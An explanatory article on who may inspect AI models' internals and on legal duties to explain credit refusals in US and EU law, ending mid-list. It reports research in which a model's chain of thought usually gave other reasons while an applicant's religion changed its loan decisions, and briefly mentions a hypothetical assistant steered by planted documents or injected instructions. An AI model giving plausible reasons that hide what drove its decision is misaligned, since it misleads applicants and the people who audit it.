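# Who may inspect the inside of AI models: access for customers, vendors, regulators and auditors

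## What there is to inspect in an AI model, and who asks to see it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text through a long series of numerical calculations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable models and mostly sell access to them over the internet. A bank or hospital that builds a product on such a model sends it questions and receives answers, but never has a copy of the model.

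Anyone who can use an AI model can judge it by its answers. Some parties also want to see the numbers inside it, the reasoning text that most customers never get, or the developer's records of how it built and tested the model. Their access depends on law, contracts and often the developer's goodwill. How much they can learn from the numbers depends on interpretability, a young field of research that tries to work out what those numbers mean.

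### One loan application, from prompt to log

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a rented model. The company that developed the model is the vendor, and the bank is its enterprise customer. The model receives each application as part of a longer text. That text begins with the system prompt, in which the bank gives standing instructions to apply its lending rules and answer "approve" or "refuse". The bank's software may also retrieve and add documents, such as the applicant's account history. Together these make up the context window, which is all the text the model has to work with.

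Software then cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model transforms layer by layer using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The intermediate results are the activations, the model's internal state while it handles this one application. Changing the income on the form changes the activations but not the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model.

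After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the scores are converted into output probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Suppose "refuse" gets 52 per cent and "approve" 47. If the software picks "refuse", the bank sees only that word, just as it would if the split had been 99 to 1.

Before they answer, many current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 does this, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*. Customers often can't read this text. For the earlier models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only a summary. The raw text is available for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw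 chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Output probabilities can be just as hard to get. In July 2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed them among the features that its reasoning models did not support.

Finally, the answer goes back to the bank, whose systems log it along with the application and the prompt. These logs last longer than much of the other material. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a study of how to investigate AI systems after something has gone wrong, points out that activations and the assembled context window exist only briefly and that operators rarely save them. If a rejected applicant complains three months later, nobody can simply look up the activations from her case. The vendor could recompute them if someone had kept both the text the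 model received and the version of the weights it used. Vendors sometimes update a model without telling customers, and the documents that the bank's software looks up change too.

Other material exists whether or not anyone applies for a loan: the weights, the training data, the source code, and the vendor's internal documents, including the results of its own tests. The vendor holds nearly all of it.

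### Black box, grey box, white box

Researchers sort access into levels with names from software testing. The usual reference is Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who added a category of their own, "outside-the-box" access, for material about how a vendor built and deployed a model. For the loan model the levels come out roughly like this:

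| Access | What a person gets | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The power to send inputs and see outputs | Whether changing one detail of an application changes the decision, and how often |
| Grey-box | Also logs, system prompts or output probabilities, but not the weights | Which instructions and documents the model had in a disputed case; how close the refusal was |
| White-box | Weights and activations, sometimes with the power to change them | Whether the applicant's religion leaves a trace inside the model, and whether removing the trace changes the decision |
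| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results | Whether old lending records taught the model a bias; whether the vendor already knew |

Black-box access can reveal more than one might expect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested almost exactly this example on seven models from 2025. They generated synthetic loan applications, made two versions of each that differed in one detail, and compared the decisions. Only pairs where the decision flipped count as evidence. If the detail has no influence, flips should go in both directions about equally often, and a statistical test shows whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, over 2,500 applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

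The chain of thought cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A bank would probably have missed the effect of religion even if it had read every chain of thought, but could have found it by running paired tests, which require no access to the model's internals.

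Arcuschin and colleagues state most of the method's limits themselves. It can detect the effect of a detail only if a person or another model has varied that detail. It can't show how religion enters the decision. It also takes thousands of queries, which a bank can run but an applicant can't, because she has only one application and one refusal.

Grey-box access helps with a different task, working out what went wrong in a particular case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's rented assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, so it can find out whether someone planted a false document among those the assistant looks up or slipped an instruction into a prompt, but it cannot inspect the model. The vendor can, so it can test whether poisoned training data caused the behavior. A regulator who sees only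 the outputs has to build a substitute model, experiment on that, and report a conclusion with much less confidence.

The access labels are less standardized than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count a partial view of the activations as grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to logs and prompts but not the model's internals, and they include the training data in white-box access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically excludes the training data. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it also lists the items covered.

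The levels of access also overlap, since a skilled user can work out a model's size and parts of its design from output probabilities alone. This is one reason Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distrust the popular picture of a single "spectrum" of access. That picture suggests that uses and risks grow together as access increases, for every component of every model, which nobody has shown.

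### Seeing and altering

The box metaphor also hides a distinction that matters a good deal in practice, between looking at a model and changing it. Bucknall and Trager built their taxonomy around what researchers do, and it has five categories:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting outputs, perhaps with their probabilities;
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples;
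- inspecting, which means viewing weights, activations and other internals;
- modifying, which means changing those internals while the model runs;
- "meta" access, to training data, earlier versions of the model and facts about its design.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that the loan model uses religion. Sampling can establish that religion affects the model's decisions. To look inside the model, she can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the applicant's religion from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, although the model may not use it. To test whether it does, she can perform an ablation, setting the relevant activations to zero or to their average and running the application again. If the refusal turns into an approval, she has evidence that those activations contributed to the refusal, which neither the probe nor the paired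 test could give her. She can also fine-tune the model to see whether a little extra training brings out behavior that the vendor's safety training had suppressed.

None of this requires a copy of the weights. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, and can ablate part of a model without knowing its original values. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the vendor's machines but cannot copy the weights. The idea goes back to Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which proposed controlled use through an online interface instead of handing over the model, with deeper access for researchers who have earned trust. Such controlled access is the standard reply to vendors who object that white-box access would give away their main asset. It is a good reply to the fear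 of copying, but an outsider who runs experiments inside the model will still learn things about its design that a competitor would pay for.

Kembery and colleagues divide an access arrangement into the aspect of the model on offer, the style of access, and the group that receives it. For example, a vendor might let government testers fine-tune a model that the public can only query. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a fourth part. It defines three levels of access for testing abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and details of the vendor's own test methods. Level 3 gives access to the activations and the full internal reports. The raw chain of thought falls under Level 1,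 though ordinary customers often can't see it.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) treats as adequate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues found that the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. They also wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

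### Who wants to look

The vendor already has full access to its model and mostly wants to decide who else gets it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that vendors usually cite trade secrets and privacy when they refuse. The worry about secrets is genuine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the stronger the access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. But a vendor can also benefit from outsiders who can tell buyers that its claims are true.

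The bank has to answer for decisions it did not compute. It wants logs, notice before the model changes, and enough insight to tell whether an error came from its own prompt or from the product. It has less use for the weights, which few banks could analyze.

It is fairly clear that regulators want to check whether the vendor and the bank obey the law, but not what access they get. The survey of who audits AI in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists regulators as having grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun take the regulator as their typical black-box investigator. Both are probably right about different regulators, since an agency with a statutory power to demand documents is in a different position from one that arrives after an incident and depends on the vendor's cooperation.

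Outside evaluators, who test a model or check a vendor's claims without working for the vendor, ask for the most access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They accept that much of what auditors see should stay confidential. They base this role on the financial auditor, who reads a company's books in private and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

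The loan applicant has no use for a file of weights. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether the reason was lawful, and what she could do about it. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation in some jurisdictions, including the European Union. The loan experiment shows why the quality of that explanation matters. A letter that copied its reasons from the chain of thought would have given her debt-to-income ratio as a plausible reason and left out the sentence that changed the decision.

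### Rights, contracts and favors

Two people with identical access can be in very different positions, depending on what stands behind it.

A legal right comes from legislation or a court. Its holder can enforce it against an unwilling vendor, and the vendor can't withdraw it. A contractual right covers only what is in the contract the two parties signed. If the bank negotiated for six months of logs, it can sue for them, but its claim to new logs ends with the contract. The applicant, who signed nothing with the vendor, generally can't sue for them. A favor is access that a vendor chooses to grant and may narrow or stop without breaking any promise.

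Outside evaluators usually get access only if the vendor chooses to invite them. A contract then sets the questions, the dates and what the evaluator may publish, and sometimes lets the vendor redact the report. Brundage and colleagues describe these as bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who pushes every clause to its limit may not get another contract, even without breaching the first.

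*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines how far such arrangements fall short of what lawmakers have in mind. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that its accepted evidence seems to presuppose with the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call the shortfall the audit gap, and they found it in all seven of the instruments they examined most closely. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because a statute seldom states what access it presupposes and they had to judge that for themselves.

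More access alone would not close the gap. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, each of the 80 layers outputs 8,192 numbers per token, so a loan application of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million activations. A vendor could send the bank all of them, and the bank would know no more about the refusal than before. The twelve researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluating models, but differed on how attainable they were. Three years later, Seth and Sankarapu judged that interpretability was still not mature enough to verify the most serious safety claims on its own. In any case of access, whether it rests on a statute, a contract or an invitation, it therefore matters both who was allowed to see what and whether they could understand it.

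## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Congress gave Americans a legal right to know why a lender refused them credit in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Under the act, as published in the U.S. Code (2021), a lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and anyone it refuses is entitled to a statement of reasons. The lender can send the statement with the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for it. The statement must give the specific reasons, according to a clause reproduced on the legal website OpenJurist. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

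Lenders explain a refusal in a letter called an adverse action notice. The notice gives the applicant no access to the lender's scoring system, but the lender has to understand that system well enough to write a truthful letter. Credit is therefore a good case for studying what happens when an old duty to explain decisions applies to models that are hard to explain.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Telling an applicant only that she fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.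 If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must mention it, even if that seems odd to her.

The rule otherwise requires little. The CFPB suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

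According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), Congress required lenders to explain refusals partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The requirement was also meant to educate applicants, who could then improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. A reason that serves one of these purposes may be of little use for the other, and this matters when there is more than one way to choose the reasons.

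### Points that add up

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. Here is an invented one with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Card balances | 55 | 70 | 65 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 140 | 205 | 185 |

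The CFPB gives two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. On this scorecard, payment history comes first, at 30 points below, and length of residence second, at 20. The lender can instead compare her with the average for all applicants. Length of residence then comes first, still 20 points below, and payment history second, at 15. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

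Even a scorecard doesn't always yield a single main reason. But once the lender has picked a comparison group, a clerk could work out the reasons by hand, using subtraction, and another clerk could check them. Poor payment history takes 30 points off this applicant's score regardless of her balances or how long she has lived at her address.

### Points that do not add up

Lenders have a reason to want models more complicated than a scorecard, because they can predict defaults more accurately. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, built several credit models with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, using the records of just over 600,000 people. Their logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does, used 44 pieces of information per person. When it compared a borrower who later defaulted with one who did not, it rated the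 defaulter as riskier 82.0 per cent of the time. XGBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, used all 652 pieces of information and did so 87.1 per cent of the time.

Such models have an advantage partly because they can pick up interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a model takes 60 points off an applicant's score because of a missed payment (A), high card balances (B) and a short credit history (C). To find what each contributed, the lender runs the model again with some of her details replaced by those of an approved applicant. A alone lowers the score by 30 points, B alone by 10, and C alone has no effect. A and B together lower it by 40, A and C by 30, and B and C by 40. A short history therefore doesn't lower the score by itself, but it increases the effect of high balances from 10 points to 40.

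Shapley values are the most common way to work out how many of the 60 points the lender should attribute to the balances. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The lender adds the three factors one at a time and notes how many points each takes off the score. Because the result depends on the order, the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the points for each factor.

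| Order of arrival | Missed payment (A) | High balances (B) | Short history (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 26.7 | 21.7 | 11.7 |

The averages add up to 60, apart from rounding, so the method counts every lost point exactly once. It ranks the missed payment as the first reason.

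A lender could also use a simpler method and calculate how many points the applicant would get back if one problem went away and the other two stayed. Without the missed payment, she would lose 40 points instead of 60, so she would get back 20. She would get back 30 without the high balances and 20 without the short history. The high balances now rank first, and the figures add up to 70, more than she lost. One cause is double counting. With the missed payment in place, she loses 20 of the points only when high balances and a short history occur together, and those 20 count in full toward both.

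Both methods are defensible. Shapley values suit a reader who wants to know how much each factor contributed to the refusal. Removing one factor at a time suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next. If she missed approval by 25 points, paying down her cards would have got her the loan, but a clean payment record would not have. On a scorecard, the two methods always agree if they use the same comparison, because each factor lowers the score by the same number of points regardless of the order in which factors are considered.

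With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all of them, since the CFPB's interpretation does not require a ranking. But if a model has hundreds of inputs, the lender has to leave some out. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the choice of method determines whether the applicant learns about a problem. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to her risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries instead. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower her score by 4. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

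Removing one factor at a time can also miss reasons for a refusal, as Shanklin and colleagues also point out. If the model imposes a penalty when either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method identifies neither as a reason.

Lenders must make other choices first, including what to compare a refused applicant with. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. The method compares the applicant with an approved profile, which in the paper's illustration is a strong one, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line instead, because the notice should show where the applicant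 fell short of qualifying.

The lender also has to decide which inputs to group into one reason. If it groups all the credit card inputs together, a large Shapley value for the group doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their limit too low. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley formula doesn't determine the grouping or the comparison profile.

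Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that the legal term "principal reason" is ambiguous enough to cover many different explanations, and that adopting a formula would suggest a precision the law doesn't have. A lender could therefore choose, from several defensible methods, the one whose reasons are hardest to dispute.

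### Complexity as an excuse

The CFPB dealt with lenders that cannot give accurate reasons under any method. Its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions based on complex algorithms* (May 2022) bars lenders from using a complex algorithm if that means they can't give specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by claiming that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

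A footnote covers software that explains a model's decisions after the fact, as most Shapley tools do. The CFPB warned that such explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models. The agency did not specify how to check.

The CFPB (2023) issued the second circular in September of that year. It concerned the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB said a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason on the list and that is not the real one. If an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treated profession as a guide to income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, since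 "purchasing history" would be too vague.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the agency described the withdrawal as not necessarily final while it reviewed its guidance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The agency doesn't seem to have changed its view of the law. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

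The withdrawal also had limited effect because the circulars had never been binding. They set out the CFPB's reading of the act and Regulation B, both of which remain in force. The agency did, however, amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the amendment kept the notice duty and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

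As of late 2026, a lender with an opaque model still owes its applicants accurate reasons, and Regulation B contains no exception for complexity. But the agency no longer states publicly that it would read the rule this way. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general also enforce consumer finance law and can interpret the rule the same way on their own, but a lender deciding how much to spend on explanations may well feel less pressure than in 2023.

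### Checking the explanations

A lender that takes the 2022 footnote seriously and wants to check its explanations would need a measure of their accuracy, but these measures also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of these, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, disagree in the example of the 60 lost points.

Sufficiency measures how much of the result remains if only the named factor is present. The missed payment ranks first on this test, since it takes off 30 points alone, while high balances take off 10. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the result disappears without the named factor, and high balances rank first on that test, by 30 points to 20. A lender that wanted to name just one reason could therefore cite a respectable test for either. A notice that named both would be less contentious,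 because removing the missed payment and the high balances together eliminates the whole penalty, and removing any other pair does not.

Blattner and Spiess tried to avoid this problem by testing whether explanation tools gave lenders and applicants what they need. Their data covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and their models predicted serious delinquency within two years. Seven companies that sell explanation tools applied them to the same set of models. The researchers also tested free tools, including SHAP, which approximates Shapley values because exact ones would take too long to compute, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for applicants similar to the one being explained.

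Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's score, so the researchers could only test the tools' explanations indirectly, in two ways. First, if a tool identifies certain features as the reasons for a refusal, other applicants who are similar on those features should mostly be refused too. Second, improving those features should lower the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen features or features closely correlated with the identified ones.

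Some tools passed both checks on simple and complex models, while others did no better than the random picks. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on the complex models, so the choice of tool matters more when a lender moves to a complex model. No law makes a lender test its tool against random picks, so an applicant cannot know whether the reasons in her notice came from a tool that does better than they do.

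The good tools also mostly agreed with one another, more than the theory might suggest. They disagreed more on complex models, but largely over closely related features. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments where a complex model has separate ones for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. Most of the disagreement went away when Blattner and Spiess grouped related features, a step that looked like an arbitrary choice in the Shapley calculation. An applicant who reads "mortgage delinquency" on her notice doesn't care which of the three inputs the tool picked.

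The tools were less helpful for showing applicants how to get approved. The researchers found that realistic changes to only a few of the features a tool named were unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval within a year, even with the best tools. Improving whole groups of related features was a more plausible way to get approved.

The study covers only the first half of writing a notice. The data provider had hidden the names of some features, so the researchers couldn't test how lenders turn a tool's output into the standard phrases that applicants read. Much could go wrong in that step, because software has to reduce hundreds of features to four phrases. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and all of them worked from a fixed list of features. A language model that reads an application as free text has no such list, so a lender using one would have to define the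 factors before running this kind of test. The lender couldn't just rely on the model's own explanation, because Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion changed loan decisions while the chain of thought usually gave other reasons.

### Did the duty work?

The law has arguably produced notices that do not explain refusals. The rule lets a lender name a factor without saying what was wrong with it. Blattner and Spiess report that lenders can use broad standard phrases partly to avoid revealing how they assess applicants. They also found that acting on a short list of features would seldom turn a refusal into an approval, which defeats much of the notices' educational purpose.

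Machine learning does not cause most of the vagueness in these reasons. "Length of residence" was just as uninformative when it came from a scorecard, and the CFPB's interpretation expressly allows it. Better explanation tools would not help an applicant whose lender can legally give only that phrase as a reason.

The other reading is that the duty affected lenders before they sent any notices, by keeping them to models they could explain. Blattner and Spiess write that many lenders hesitated to use machine learning, or used only restricted forms of it, because they weren't sure they could trust the models and comply with the rules. Some developers began with the explanation they would have to give and designed the model to fit it. Others added constraints so that, for example, more missed payments could never improve a score. According to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI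 for Credit Decisioning* (2022), one credit union association feared that the first circular would further discourage its members from using beneficial technology, while another expected little effect because few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms.

The notice duty is not the only reason for this caution, since bank supervisors' rules on models also encourage it. If only opaque models predicted well, keeping lenders away from them would mean refusing people who would have repaid. The performance figures in Blattner and Spiess's study suggest that the loss of accuracy is smaller than that would imply. Four of the companies built six models on the same data. One used just 20 features and a design meant to be transparent, and another had constraints of the kind just described. The scores were published without identifying the models, but even the weakest of the six ranked a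 defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter 84.4 per cent of the time. Both of these models therefore beat the logistic regression, at 82.0, and came within 2.7 percentage points of the best model. Even that difference may be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and results from one set of credit-card data may not hold for mortgages or business loans.

The second reading seems stronger, at least as an account of how the duty affected lenders. It also weakens the claim that transparency rules fail when the technology to comply does not exist. A lender that couldn't explain a complex model could still obey the law by using a simpler one, and apparently many did.

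This protection weakens as explanation tools spread. A lender that can use a Shapley tool to produce four plausible reasons from almost any model no longer has to choose a simpler model in order to send a notice. The accuracy of the reasons then depends on the lender's own checks or on an agency that asks to see the model. Applicants can dispute errors in their credit records, but they can't check the notice against the model because they can't see it.

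## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a person turned down by an algorithm can ask for an explanation. If the company says the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Legislators passed the law behind this right in April 2016, but its wording was unclear, and the EU's highest court did not confirm the right until nearly nine years later.

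The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A bank that scores its own applicants is a controller.

### Four articles and a recital

Three of the articles require controllers to give people information. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds on her. In each case the controller must tell her if it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her.

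Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

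The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, and not on that list. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. They relied on the regulation's phrase about meaningful information. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and they expected this to be hard for neural networks.

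Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right existed. Among their arguments was that the European Parliament had wanted an explanation included in the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that the negotiators left it out on purpose. They also argued that a controller has to give the information under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought those words should have the same meaning there. On their reading, a bank could comply with the law by telling every applicant that its model considers income, debts and payment history, without telling a rejected applicant why it had refused her.

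The timing argument is weaker for Article 15, because a person can make her request after the decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her other rights, and that she can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. By the time *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, was written, most academics and data protection authorities accepted that Article 15 could support a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court had not yet settled the matter.

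### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt also proposed counterfactual explanations, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, as a kind of explanation that companies could give whether or not the law required one. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's details that would have altered the decision.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 450 points and the pass mark is 480. She earns €24,000 a year, owes €9,000 and has lived at her address for one year. The lender changes one figure at a time and runs the model again. It finds that every extra €1,000 of income adds 5 points, every €1,000 less debt adds 4, and every further year at the address adds 10. She could have gained the missing 30 points in any of these ways:

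| Factor | Change needed | Typical variation among applicants | Change divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €6,000 more | €10,000 | 0.6 |
| Debt | €7,500 less | €5,000 | 1.5 |
| Time at address | 3 years more | 4 years | 0.75 |

Euros and years can't be compared directly, so the lender divides each change by how much that factor usually varies. Income then needs the smallest change, and the lender would write in the letter, "If you had earned €30,000 instead of €24,000, we would have approved your loan." When several factors change together, the lender adds up the scaled changes and looks for the combination with the lowest total that would lead to approval.

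Counterfactuals appeal to companies because neither the lender nor the applicant has to examine the inside of the model. A lender can find one by submitting altered applications, even to a neural network that nobody understands, and the applicant can follow the answer without knowing what the model's weights are. The lender's letter also reveals little that a competitor could use, because it discloses only one point at which the decision changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

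Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how the method scales each factor. If applicants' time at their address typically varied by six years instead of four, three more years would count as 0.5 and would replace income in the letter. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan list this kind of scaling among the method's hidden assumptions in their paper on principal reasons. A true counterfactual can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If the model deducted 40 points for her neighborhood, the sentence about her income would still be correct but wouldn't mention the deduction. Unlike Shapley values, a single counterfactual doesn't explain the factors it leaves unchanged.

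### SCHUFA: who owes the explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a private company that supplies German banks with credit scores.

A SCHUFA score led a lender to refuse credit to a person known in the case as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

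SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. On that view, SCHUFA owed OQ no information about automated decisions, and the bank generally didn't have that information to give. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A bank employee who signs off on scores therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

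The Court did not settle what SCHUFA had to tell OQ. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling fits a credit agency better than the vendor of a language model, because SCHUFA chose the factors and scored a named person. A bank that rents a general model writes its own instructions and would probably be the controller, so it would owe the explanation even though it can't see inside the model. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that a supplier which processes data on a controller's behalf must help it answer such requests, but the supplier can explain its model only as far as it understands it.

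### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation has to contain

The second case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

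CK had received only a score and a statement that D&B had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain why she had been judged unable to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the law.

That decision was final, but CK still couldn't get it enforced. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, held that D&B had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should hand over. The expert's list included:

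- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had given her on each factor;
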